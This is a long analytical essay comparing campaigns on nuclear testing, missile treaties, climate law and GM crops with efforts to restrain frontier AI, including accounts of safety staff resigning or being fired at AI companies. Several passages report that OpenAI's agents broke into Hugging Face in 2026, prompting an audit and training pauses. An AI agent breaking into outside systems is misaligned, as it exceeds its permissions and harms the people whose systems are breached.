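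The scientists had more influence once they could speak publicly. In October 1945 President Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new atomic energy commission sweeping powers. According to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to it, though Oppenheimer and Fermi found it acceptable. That November, Manhattan Project veterans founded what became the Federation of American Scientists. Congress instead passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which put nuclear weapons under civilian control. The federation's *Our History* calls the group instrumental in this outcome, though that is its own assessment. The scientists never got international control, the Franck Report's main goal.

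### The 1963 test ban

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. Radioactive fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and fear of it spread around the world. In 1957, American campaigners founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). Officials noticed the change in opinion, and John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, warned President Eisenhower that the political losses from more testing would outweigh "the slight military gains", according to Peace Voice. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 but failed to agree on a treaty, and testing resumed in 1961.

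Meanwhile, scientists were working through private contacts. Rotblat had helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met as individuals rather than as government representatives. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits these meetings with laying the groundwork for the test ban. Rethinking Security (2025) gives the example of a 1962 meeting where participants developed the idea of sealed "black boxes" to detect underground explosions by their seismic waves.

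The final treaty casts doubt on that example. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so it didn't need the boxes. According to Physics Today, American and Soviet experts had interpreted the same seismic data along national lines, and their governments left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to detect small ones. Pugwash may still have helped by building trust, but that is much harder to trace.

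Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, was an outsider who gained an inside role, carrying messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Early in 1963, a dispute over inspections had stalled the test ban talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections a year, believing this would satisfy Kennedy, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. On March 12 Kennedy met Cousins for 80 minutes and urged him to see Khrushchev again. In *Peace For All Time*, Kuznick credits Cousins with making the thaw between the two leaders possible. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, is more cautious and describes Cousins's part as small, though important and overlooked.

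Kennedy then used an outside campaign himself. The treaty needed the Senate's approval, and he promised his full support to a citizens' committee, coordinated by Cousins, that set out to win over the public (Waging Nonviolence, 2013). The Senate approved it in September by 80 to 19.

A writer in *The New York Review of Books* doubted that public opinion alone would have produced the treaty, and gave more weight to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 and to Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Both accounts could be right. Fear of fallout had kept a test ban on the agenda for years, so a proposal was ready when the crisis made the leaders want one. In *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel draws a similar conclusion from this treaty and several later ones, arguing that politicians are more likely to listen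 to scientists when the public is engaged.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout without stopping the arms race. The United States continued testing underground until 1992, and public interest in disarmament faded for years. Campaigners who win support because of one visible harm can lose that support when a government fixes only that harm.

### The Freeze and the 1987 missile treaty

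In 1979 the NATO allies decided to put new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate with the Soviet Union over Soviet missiles. Huge protests followed in Europe. In the United States, a movement called for both sides to freeze their arsenals, and on June 12, 1982, about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park.

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that pressure from antinuclear movements restrained governments. His best evidence concerns the "zero option", President Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range ones. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner quotes several officials who say the proposal's designers expected Moscow to refuse, which would let the deployment go ahead. But Reagan and his advisers also recalled wanting an answer to the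 European protesters. Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the administration had taken the idea from the protesters' banners.

Moscow did refuse, and the first American missiles arrived in 1983 despite the protests. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and eventually accepted an agreement much like the zero option. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Reagan would have struggled to reject his own proposal, even though some of his officials had designed it to fail.

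Wittner concludes that modern nuclear arms control resulted "primarily" from a worldwide citizens' campaign. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that European protest influenced when the United States negotiated and what it offered. In November 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", offering to cancel the planned deployment of American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its intermediate-range missiles. The Central Park rally took place seven months later, so it can't have inspired the proposal. Neither superpower adopted the nuclear freeze that the American movement wanted, and the 1987 INF Treaty also depended on Gorbachev, whom Western protesters hadn't brought to power.

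Others credit military strength. They argue that Moscow gave up its missiles because NATO deployed its own, and that if protesters had stopped the deployment, the West would have had nothing to trade. This explanation fits the sequence of events at least as well as Wittner's does. A broader argument is that Reagan's military spending and his planned space-based missile defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative, forced the Soviet Union to compete until it could no longer afford to. Abrams (2001), in *The End of the Cold War*, dismisses this as conservative mythology. One piece of evidence against it is that the Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev led studies advising Moscow not to copy Reagan's program, since cheaper countermeasures could defeat it.

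The political scientist Matthew Evangelista emphasizes a third cause, contacts between scientists and physicians across the Cold War divide. In *Unarmed Forces*, he argues that these networks influenced Soviet as well as American policy. For example, according to the firsthand account *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who had contacts among senior American physicists, traveled to Britain with Gorbachev in 1984 and became a close adviser. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests. In May 1986, Velikhov agreed with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to monitor both countries' test sites. By July, American seismologists were setting up stations in Kazakhstan.

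This openness impressed the US House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to halt tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took six more years to agree to a moratorium. Von Hippel and colleagues took part in these events, so they may overstate their influence, but the steps they describe are specific and have dates. American outsiders influenced Soviet policy through a Soviet insider and then used the result to persuade Congress. It probably mattered that Gorbachev already wanted reform, and the same scientists might have achieved little under his predecessors.

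### The failed US climate bill

By 2009 many American environmental leaders were relying on an inside strategy. The US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, had negotiated a detailed plan for "cap and trade", in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to pollute. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) reports that the coalition's businesses were supposed to deliver Republican votes. The House passed a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, but in July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader abandoned the effort without holding a vote.

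In the best-known diagnosis, *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) argues that the coalition's structure weakened the environmentalists. A company could help write a favorable bill while its trade association lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such alternative and had to defend each compromise to keep the coalition from collapsing, so they kept conceding more, such as free permits for polluters.

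The climate campaigners spent heavily on reaching the public. One group reportedly sent about 200 organizers to 28 states and spent some $50 million on advertising. But the advertisements promised jobs and cleaner energy in general terms, without explaining what the cap-and-trade bill would do for a family. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of Americans said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents told families that the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

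Skocpol compares the climate campaign with the one for health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, had built local networks that could press wavering Democrats in their own districts. These networks kept pushing when the bill was in danger that January. Insiders whom Skocpol and a colleague interviewed dismissed the group's efforts, but Skocpol thinks they probably helped the bill pass. She infers this from two campaigns that also differed in other ways. For example, regional interests divided Democrats over coal and oil.

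A reply in Grist argued that luck decided the outcome. It said that without the recession, or without the Senate rule that requires 60 votes to end debate on most bills, the climate bill would have passed and everyone would be praising the same strategy. Skocpol doesn't show that a stronger movement could have won 60 votes in the Senate. The Carbon Tax Center (2013) blamed the design of the bill, which hid the price it put on carbon. Bill McKibben, a climate writer and campaigner, objected in Grist that passing a bill is at best half of what is needed, because a small carbon price would no longer do enough to limit warming. Skocpol's comparison with health reform is weakest on this point, since partial health reform still helps people.

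### How climate became a party issue in the US

Cap and trade had looked like a safe choice because Republicans had supported it. The first President Bush signed a law creating a similar system for acid rain in 1990, and John McCain, the party's candidate for president in 2008, had sponsored climate bills. By 2010 no Republican senator would support any version of cap and trade.

Skocpol measures the change with scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 on how often they vote its way. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 24 points in 1970, 29 in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Ordinary voters moved much less. From the mid-1990s to 2006, the parties' supporters differed by only 10 to 15 points on whether the government spent too little on the environment. Part of the growing gap in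 Congress may be due to the League including more climate votes in its scores.

Republican politicians therefore moved well before their voters did. Skocpol attributes this to industry lobbying, anti-tax groups and conservative think tanks that challenged climate science. Of 141 books skeptical of environmentalism published between 1972 and 2005, 130 had links to such think tanks, though Skocpol acknowledges that this doesn't prove the books changed any votes. In 2009 Tea Party activists added grassroots pressure, and the moderate Republicans the coalition had planned to bargain with now risked losing their primary elections if they compromised on climate.

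### Sunrise and the Inflation Reduction Act

The next attempt had a stronger outside movement. In November 2018, young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the leader of the House Democrats, to demand a "Green New Deal" of public investment in clean energy and jobs. In 2020, Sunrise's co-founder Varshini Prakash joined a task force that advised Joe Biden's presidential campaign on climate, and climate action became one of his main promises.

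Passing a law still depended on a few people. Democrats used a budget procedure that needed only a simple majority, but in an evenly divided Senate they couldn't lose a single vote. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, rejected a larger bill in December 2021. He then negotiated privately with Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, and they announced a deal on the Inflation Reduction Act on July 27, 2022. The law provided about $369 billion for energy and climate, relying mostly on tax credits and other subsidies rather than limits on emissions. It also required the government to offer more land and offshore areas for oil and gas drilling.

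Congressional staff held a sit-in at Schumer's office on July 25 to demand that he reopen climate talks with Manchin, but the two senators had already resumed talking in secret the week before. The deal two days after the sit-in is therefore weak evidence that the protest worked. It is more plausible that Sunrise helped make climate a Democratic priority and that Manchin then decided what the law would contain. Even that is uncertain, since clean energy had become much cheaper and Democratic voters were already growing more concerned about the climate.

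No Republican voted for the act. In July 2025 a Republican Congress and President Trump repealed much of it, even though a large share of the new investment had gone to Republican districts. They ended tax credits for electric cars that September and for home energy improvements that December, and greatly shortened those for wind and solar power. Credits for nuclear power and batteries survived with new restrictions. The movement and the negotiators had produced a law that neither could protect after an election, though the factories and solar farms already built remained.

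### Britain's net-zero target and Just Stop Oil

People often credit Extinction Rebellion with Britain's 2019 commitment to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The group blocked roads and bridges in London that April, and Berglund and colleagues found that newspapers mentioned it more than 4,000 times that month. Parliament declared a climate emergency on May 1 and approved the target in June.

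The UK government asked its official climate advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, two weeks before Extinction Rebellion's public launch. The advisers recommended 2050, while the protesters wanted 2025. The protests can't explain why the review began, but they may have made the government quicker to accept its result. Big Issue reports that searches for terms such as "climate emergency" rose by 2,000% in 2019 and spiked around major acts of civil disobedience. This shows that the protests attracted attention, but not that ministers would have rejected the advisers' recommendation without them.

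Just Stop Oil's campaign from 2022 to 2025 is a harder test because so many people disliked it, and only 16% of the public viewed the group favorably. Berglund and colleagues asked whether the campaign had been counterproductive by turning the public against climate policy or climate activism, weakening policy, or increasing the repression of protest. They counted newspaper articles, coded a sample of them and compiled polls.

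Concern about climate change barely changed during the campaign. Social Change Lab had found something similar in three surveys around Just Stop Oil's first large protests in April 2022, and support for climate policies didn't fall. The group also seems to have drawn attention to its main issue. The number of articles mentioning oil or gas licenses rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after coverage of the group increased. However, only about 14% of articles about Just Stop Oil mentioned licenses. Journalists quoted activists in most of the sampled articles from April 2022, but in only about half as many by June 2023.

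Opinion did turn against the group's demand for a ban on new licenses for a while. In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed it, but by July opponents outnumbered supporters. Berglund and colleagues attribute this mainly to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security, because most of the change was among Conservative voters and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. That reasoning isn't conclusive, since ministers used the group's unpopularity in those arguments. By February 2025 supporters outnumbered opponents again.

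The Labour government elected in 2024 kept its policy of issuing no new oil and gas licenses, and Just Stop Oil claimed victory when it stopped its protests in March 2025. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have acted differently without the group. They think the strongest argument that the group was counterproductive is that the previous government cited it to justify harsher laws against protest. Only 29% of respondents to a 2023 survey favored prison for disruptive but nonviolent protest in general, but a majority in a 2024 survey approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil activists. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other civil disobedience groups, though not to Just Stop Oil.

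Political agreement on climate policy has also weakened in Britain. The House of Commons approved the 2019 target without a formal vote, but in 2025 the Conservatives pledged to repeal the law that contains it. Passing a policy with little public debate can leave its supporters unprepared to defend it later.

### The campaign against genetically modified crops

Outsiders stopped genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe for years. In the early 1990s, few Europeans knew much about the crops, and the companies behind them expected large profits. Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The first GM imports had arrived during a scare over mad cow disease, which was unrelated to genetic modification but had damaged trust in food regulators.

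Campaigners pressured supermarkets, which had little to lose by removing GM ingredients because shoppers gained almost nothing from them. Green parties and other allies held office in several countries, and national governments could obstruct approvals for the whole European Union. The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004, and its farmers have grown very few since. By 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops, compared with roughly 0.1 million in Europe.

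The campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops shows that outside pressure can defeat a well-funded industry without huge marches or a disaster caused by the technology. It also shows that pressure can succeed when the evidence of danger is weak, since major scientific reviews have found approved GM foods as safe to eat as conventional ones. But the campaign blocked the crops in one region while they spread elsewhere. That would be a serious limitation for anyone worried about a dangerous AI model that people could use, or that could cause harm, anywhere.

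### Private developers, speed, visible harm and verification

Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled their countries' bombs and could order a halt to tests. Private companies build frontier AI, so in this respect AI is more like fossil fuels or GM crops. An AI company can help to draft a safety law while its trade association fights it, as companies in the climate partnership could. Business customers might give campaigners some of the leverage over AI companies that supermarkets gave them over GM companies, but those customers gain much more from AI than shoppers did from GM food. Governments also want AI for military and economic power, which makes them less willing to stop its development.

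Disarmament and climate campaigns were slow compared with the pace of AI development. The test ban came nine years after the Bikini explosion, the missile treaty six years after the zero option was proposed, and a major US climate law twelve years after cap and trade failed. There may be little time to act once a technology works, as the scientists who meant to speak up after the first bomb test found.

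Fallout gave people a reason to fear distant nuclear weapons because they could picture it in their children's milk. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 may have given people a similar reason to fear AI, but most AI failures leave nothing an ordinary person can see. If companies fix the kind of failure that made the news but not the larger danger, public pressure could fade, as it did after the 1963 test ban treaty.

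An agreement to limit AI would also be harder to verify than a ban on atmospheric tests, which scatter fallout that other countries can detect. Even for underground explosions, disputes over verification delayed ratification of a 1974 treaty until 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspectors can find a large data center by its size and electricity use, but they can't tell from either whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Work on verification can start early, as it did when the seismologists in Kazakhstan built and tested monitoring equipment while the US government still opposed a test ban. The "Pacing the Frontier" signers asked for similar preparation.

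## The record of safety staff inside frontier AI companies

Unlike the scientists behind the Franck Report, safety staff at frontier AI companies can resign and say why publicly, as several did in 2026. Those who stay are betting they can change more from inside.

### How a job can help

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sets out the usual case for taking such a job. Researchers inside a company can test safety techniques on stronger models and with more computing power than they would have elsewhere. Other staff write the company's safety policies, which may then spread to rivals. In 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example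 influenced them.

Occasionally, a safety researcher may also be present when executives decide whether to release a dangerous model, or an employee may see reckless behavior and be able to report it with evidence that no outsider has. But 80,000 Hours thinks internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations often make no difference and can backfire. It advises people not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture.

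### How a job can do harm

The main objection to working at a frontier AI company is that employees help it build dangerous AI sooner. Most jobs there, such as sales or fundraising, mainly make the company more successful. Safety research can have the same effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. The technique made models easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that experts disagree about which research does.

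One of 80,000 Hours' anonymous advisers argued that a single person does almost nothing to speed up AI development, since about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people could use it to justify unethical work.

Safety staff can also lend a company legitimacy, and hiring them leaves fewer researchers for government institutes, universities and independent evaluators.

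### Replaceability

If one candidate turns down a job, the company will often hire another. A person's impact in the job is therefore the difference between what happens when they hold it and what would happen if their likely replacement did. The usual term for this consideration is replaceability.

Suppose a company has one opening for a safety researcher and two candidates. The numbers in this invented example are units of risk per year.

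| | First choice takes the job | Runner-up takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the first choice removes | 10 (at the company) | 4 (at an evaluator) |
| Risk the runner-up removes | 2 (at a university) | 7 (at the company) |
| Risk the new employee adds by speeding up AI | 3 | 1 |
| Net risk removed | 9 | 10 |

The first-choice candidate seems to do 7 units of good by taking the job, but the world would be 1 unit safer if the runner-up took it. The answer changes if the company would leave the post empty rather than hire the runner-up. The net total is then 9 if the first choice joins and 6 if not. 80,000 Hours says that safety posts can be very hard to fill, which strengthens the case for taking one.

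80,000 Hours is unconvinced by the argument that replaceability excuses harmful work because someone else would do it anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, the person who accepts will probably do more harm than the next candidate would.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic design the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. His essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why he took the job even though he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try.

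Carlsmith responds to the objection that Anthropic does more harm than good by arguing that it is unusually likely to do useful things that only a leading company can, such as studying alarming behavior in its own models and sharing the results. He guesses that this outweighs its contribution to the AI race, and adds that one person's work can be good even inside a harmful company. But he is wary of relying on Anthropic to act well when doing so would badly hurt its business. That is a large concession, because the actions that matter most, such as dropping out of the race, would be among the most damaging to its business.

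Another objection is that safety-minded people should work on restraining AI companies, and can do that better from outside. Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks most versions of it only give researchers more time to make AI safe, so someone still has to do that research. He also thinks insiders can promote restraint, for example by helping a company share credible evidence of danger. He has less of an answer to the worry that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the field's talent, and mostly accepts that he is adding to the problem.

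Carlsmith also negotiated what he could say. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write about anything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If this arrangement failed, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

One reader commented that the essay reads like a full justification for refusing the job, and that Carlsmith could have worked toward an international treaty instead. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that. The essay therefore answers general objections to working at Anthropic but does not make the comparison with other work that replaceability calls for.

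### Decisions that staff changed and failed to change

The clearest case of employees reversing a decision came at OpenAI in November 2023, though they weren't acting for safety. The nonprofit board fired Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman appeared willing to take them to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. He soon regained control and replaced the board. A threat to leave can work when much of the workforce joins in, but this one reversed a decision by the board responsible for keeping the company to its mission.

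Safety staff had much less leverage on their own. OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, but reportedly didn't deliver it. Several senior safety staff left in spring 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left by August, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI also disbanded a team that studied whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company and said that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready.

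The safety policies that insiders wrote have lasted longer, but companies can weaken or ignore them. Carlsmith mentions complaints that Anthropic narrowed its security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by employees with access to its models. He hadn't investigated the complaints in detail, but thinks they illustrate the limits of voluntary policies. In 2024, former OpenAI employees alleged that the company had violated its own safety procedures by releasing GPT-4 in India.

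Insiders had a better result in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, count this collaboration among their proudest achievements at the company. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. The public learned more than it otherwise would have, though OpenAI still controlled what METR saw. A September 2026 letter from Senator Blumenthal's office cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI gave the auditors data on only one week of the agents' operation.

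### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter tested

The employees' letter of July 2026 had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, and Nolan reports that the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers worried mainly that AI systems could begin designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. Korbak and colleagues credit Jasmine Wang, the third author of their own letter, with coining the term "pacing".

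The letter is good evidence that senior staff share this worry. It is weaker evidence that employees can change what their companies do, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to slow such acceleration deliberately. Fortune attributed later pauses in training partly to the letter, although Altman said the break-ins had forced OpenAI's pause.

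The earlier letter about military AI was a harder test because, according to TechRadar, Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the Pentagon arrangement that Anthropic had refused.

### The warnings of September and October 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had studied how to train AI models, so he may not have been safety staff in the usual sense. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they needed to win the race because no rival would be as careful.

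Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with the posts and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already called for AI regulation, so the posts may have given him an occasion to act rather than changed his mind.

Two of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported the warning without leaving. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. These posts show that some insiders can make alarming public statements while still employed. However, both men were senior, and they described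 general dangers rather than confidential decisions at Anthropic.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped. They fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks slowing AI is technically achievable but doubts that politicians will act while nobody outside the companies can see what happens inside them. METR could help outsiders see this, but only to the extent that companies give it access.

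On October 3, David Robinson announced in an *Atlantic* essay that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson criticized the company's working habits more than any missing rule. OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this method "guarantees periodic failures". He wanted standards closer to those of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, and Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) notes that the company had recently delayed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.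 The delay doesn't settle the dispute, since a company that works by trial and error can still stop when it finds a serious problem.

Counting resignations is a poor way to measure how a company treats safety. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) includes Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic and left in February. But in the resignation letter, Sharma warned about "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one.

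### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. It said on October 1 that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies a week later.

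Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. The letter says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

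Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable so people can monitor it. The letter says he believed senior OpenAI staff supported this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He thinks OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also deny leaking information for a news article about one of OpenAI's models.

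OpenAI rejects this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and said publicly that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It hasn't published the evidence or said which rules each person broke.

Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell which side is right. The researchers wrote in their letter that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", so they could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule as managers understood it. A company also has legitimate secrets to protect, including security weaknesses. But the dispute resembles one from 2024, when OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for sharing a document with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the company had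 told him that he was fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about its poor security.

Whatever OpenAI's motives, the case shows that insiders are vulnerable when their safety work involves outside groups. The three fear that colleagues will now avoid such work and that OpenAI will restrict outside auditors. In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI says it hasn't abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

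### Who is free to speak

Much of this record comes from people who had left or were about to leave. They can speak more freely than those who stay, but they have reasons to describe the company in a way that justifies leaving. Current employees have the opposite bias, since people who believe in a company are more likely to join it and stay. They also have confidentiality duties and jobs to lose. In 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn", with stronger protection for whistleblowers, Newsday reported. Exit agreements had made it costly even for some former employees to criticize OpenAI.

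Safety staff have reasons to keep their successes quiet, since describing one may reveal confidential plans or embarrass a manager. The public record therefore probably understates what they achieve, but nobody outside can say by how much. An auditor with access to internal documents could make a better estimate by counting how often safety staff recommended a delay or a stronger safeguard, and how often the company agreed.

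### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, thinks the public evidence is already sufficient. His open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, 2026, is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He doesn't trust any company or country to build superintelligence safely, and doesn't expect adequate regulation in time.

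He also warns about self-deception. For years he dismissed colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He sees something similar in the fatalism Coxon described at Anthropic, where people concluded that the race would happen anyway and that they could only make their part of it as safe as possible.

Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", mainly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and he says he isn't judging those who stay. He offers LawZero as an alternative. He founded the nonprofit to build AI that is safe by design, and it had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero partly answers the question of what people would do if they left, but it also gives Bengio an interest in recruiting them.

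One reply is Hirschman's point that leaving an organization ("exit") can weaken efforts to change it from within ("voice"). Benton's former colleagues feel this as a personal dilemma. Carlsmith's argument also applies, since someone has to learn how to make the most advanced models safe, and outsiders may not have access to them.

Staff who leave one at a time also give up the leverage of a collective threat. In 2023, OpenAI's employees won a specific demand by threatening to leave together. Safety staff could use the same tactic to win, for example, access for outside auditors, but only if enough hard-to-replace researchers joined them. The 394 signatures from OpenAI employees on the pacing letter show that many care about the issue, but not that they would risk their jobs for it.

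These replies are much weaker for people whose work mainly makes models more capable. If they leave, the company may hire someone slightly less able, which would slow it down a little, and the safety team would lose nobody. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid most such jobs unless they trust the company's leadership to be a force for good. Staying is easiest to defend for a safety researcher whose post the company would otherwise leave empty.

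## How jobs, shares and grants can bias judgment

A safety researcher who stays at an AI company has to judge the company while depending on it for a salary, shares, information and often friends. Evaluators who need access to the company's models have a similar problem, and so do campaigners whose donors own its shares. These ties can lead to capture, in which people meant to check an organization come to serve its interests because of money, dependence or a shared outlook.

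### What counts as capture

Most research on capture concerns government regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They wanted a stricter definition because most people who allege capture never establish what caused it, according to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* Their definition excludes a single lenient decision and a lenient regulator whom the industry did nothing to influence.

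The "public interest" is hard to define. Writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing what regulators do with the law's purpose, and treats capture as a spectrum from weak to strong. Few laws specify what a company's safety staff should achieve, so the best substitutes for a legal purpose are the company's published safety policies and what employees said, before joining, that they would insist on.

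Capture can happen by four routes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Route | How it could bias someone | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | A safer decision would make their shares less valuable | People with more shares judge the same facts more favorably, or change their minds after selling |
| Career dependence | They want a promotion, or a job at the company later | They are more lenient toward likely employers than toward other companies |
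| Dependence for information | They see only what the company shows them, and could lose access | Their conclusions change when they get independent data, or soften when access is up for renewal |
| Shared identity | They trust people who resemble them | They accept a claim from a colleague that they would question from a stranger |

The law professor James Kwak calls the last route "cultural capture". His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* argues that before 2008 the financial industry won over US regulators partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public. Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. ProMarket notes that cultural capture is harder to prove than bribery or the promise of a job. A regulator who has absorbed the industry's outlook sincerely believes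 it, and so does one persuaded by good arguments.

Safety staff may also view their company favorably for reasons other than their stake in it. Suppose 80% of a company's safety staff think it does more good than harm, compared with 40% of safety researchers elsewhere. The whole gap could have existed before any of them were hired, because people who trust a company are more likely to apply. Tracking the same people's views from before they joined would rule out this explanation, but what they learn on the job could also reasonably change their minds. A better test would be to show the same information to outsiders with no stake and see whether their views change in the same direction, but confidentiality usually prevents this.

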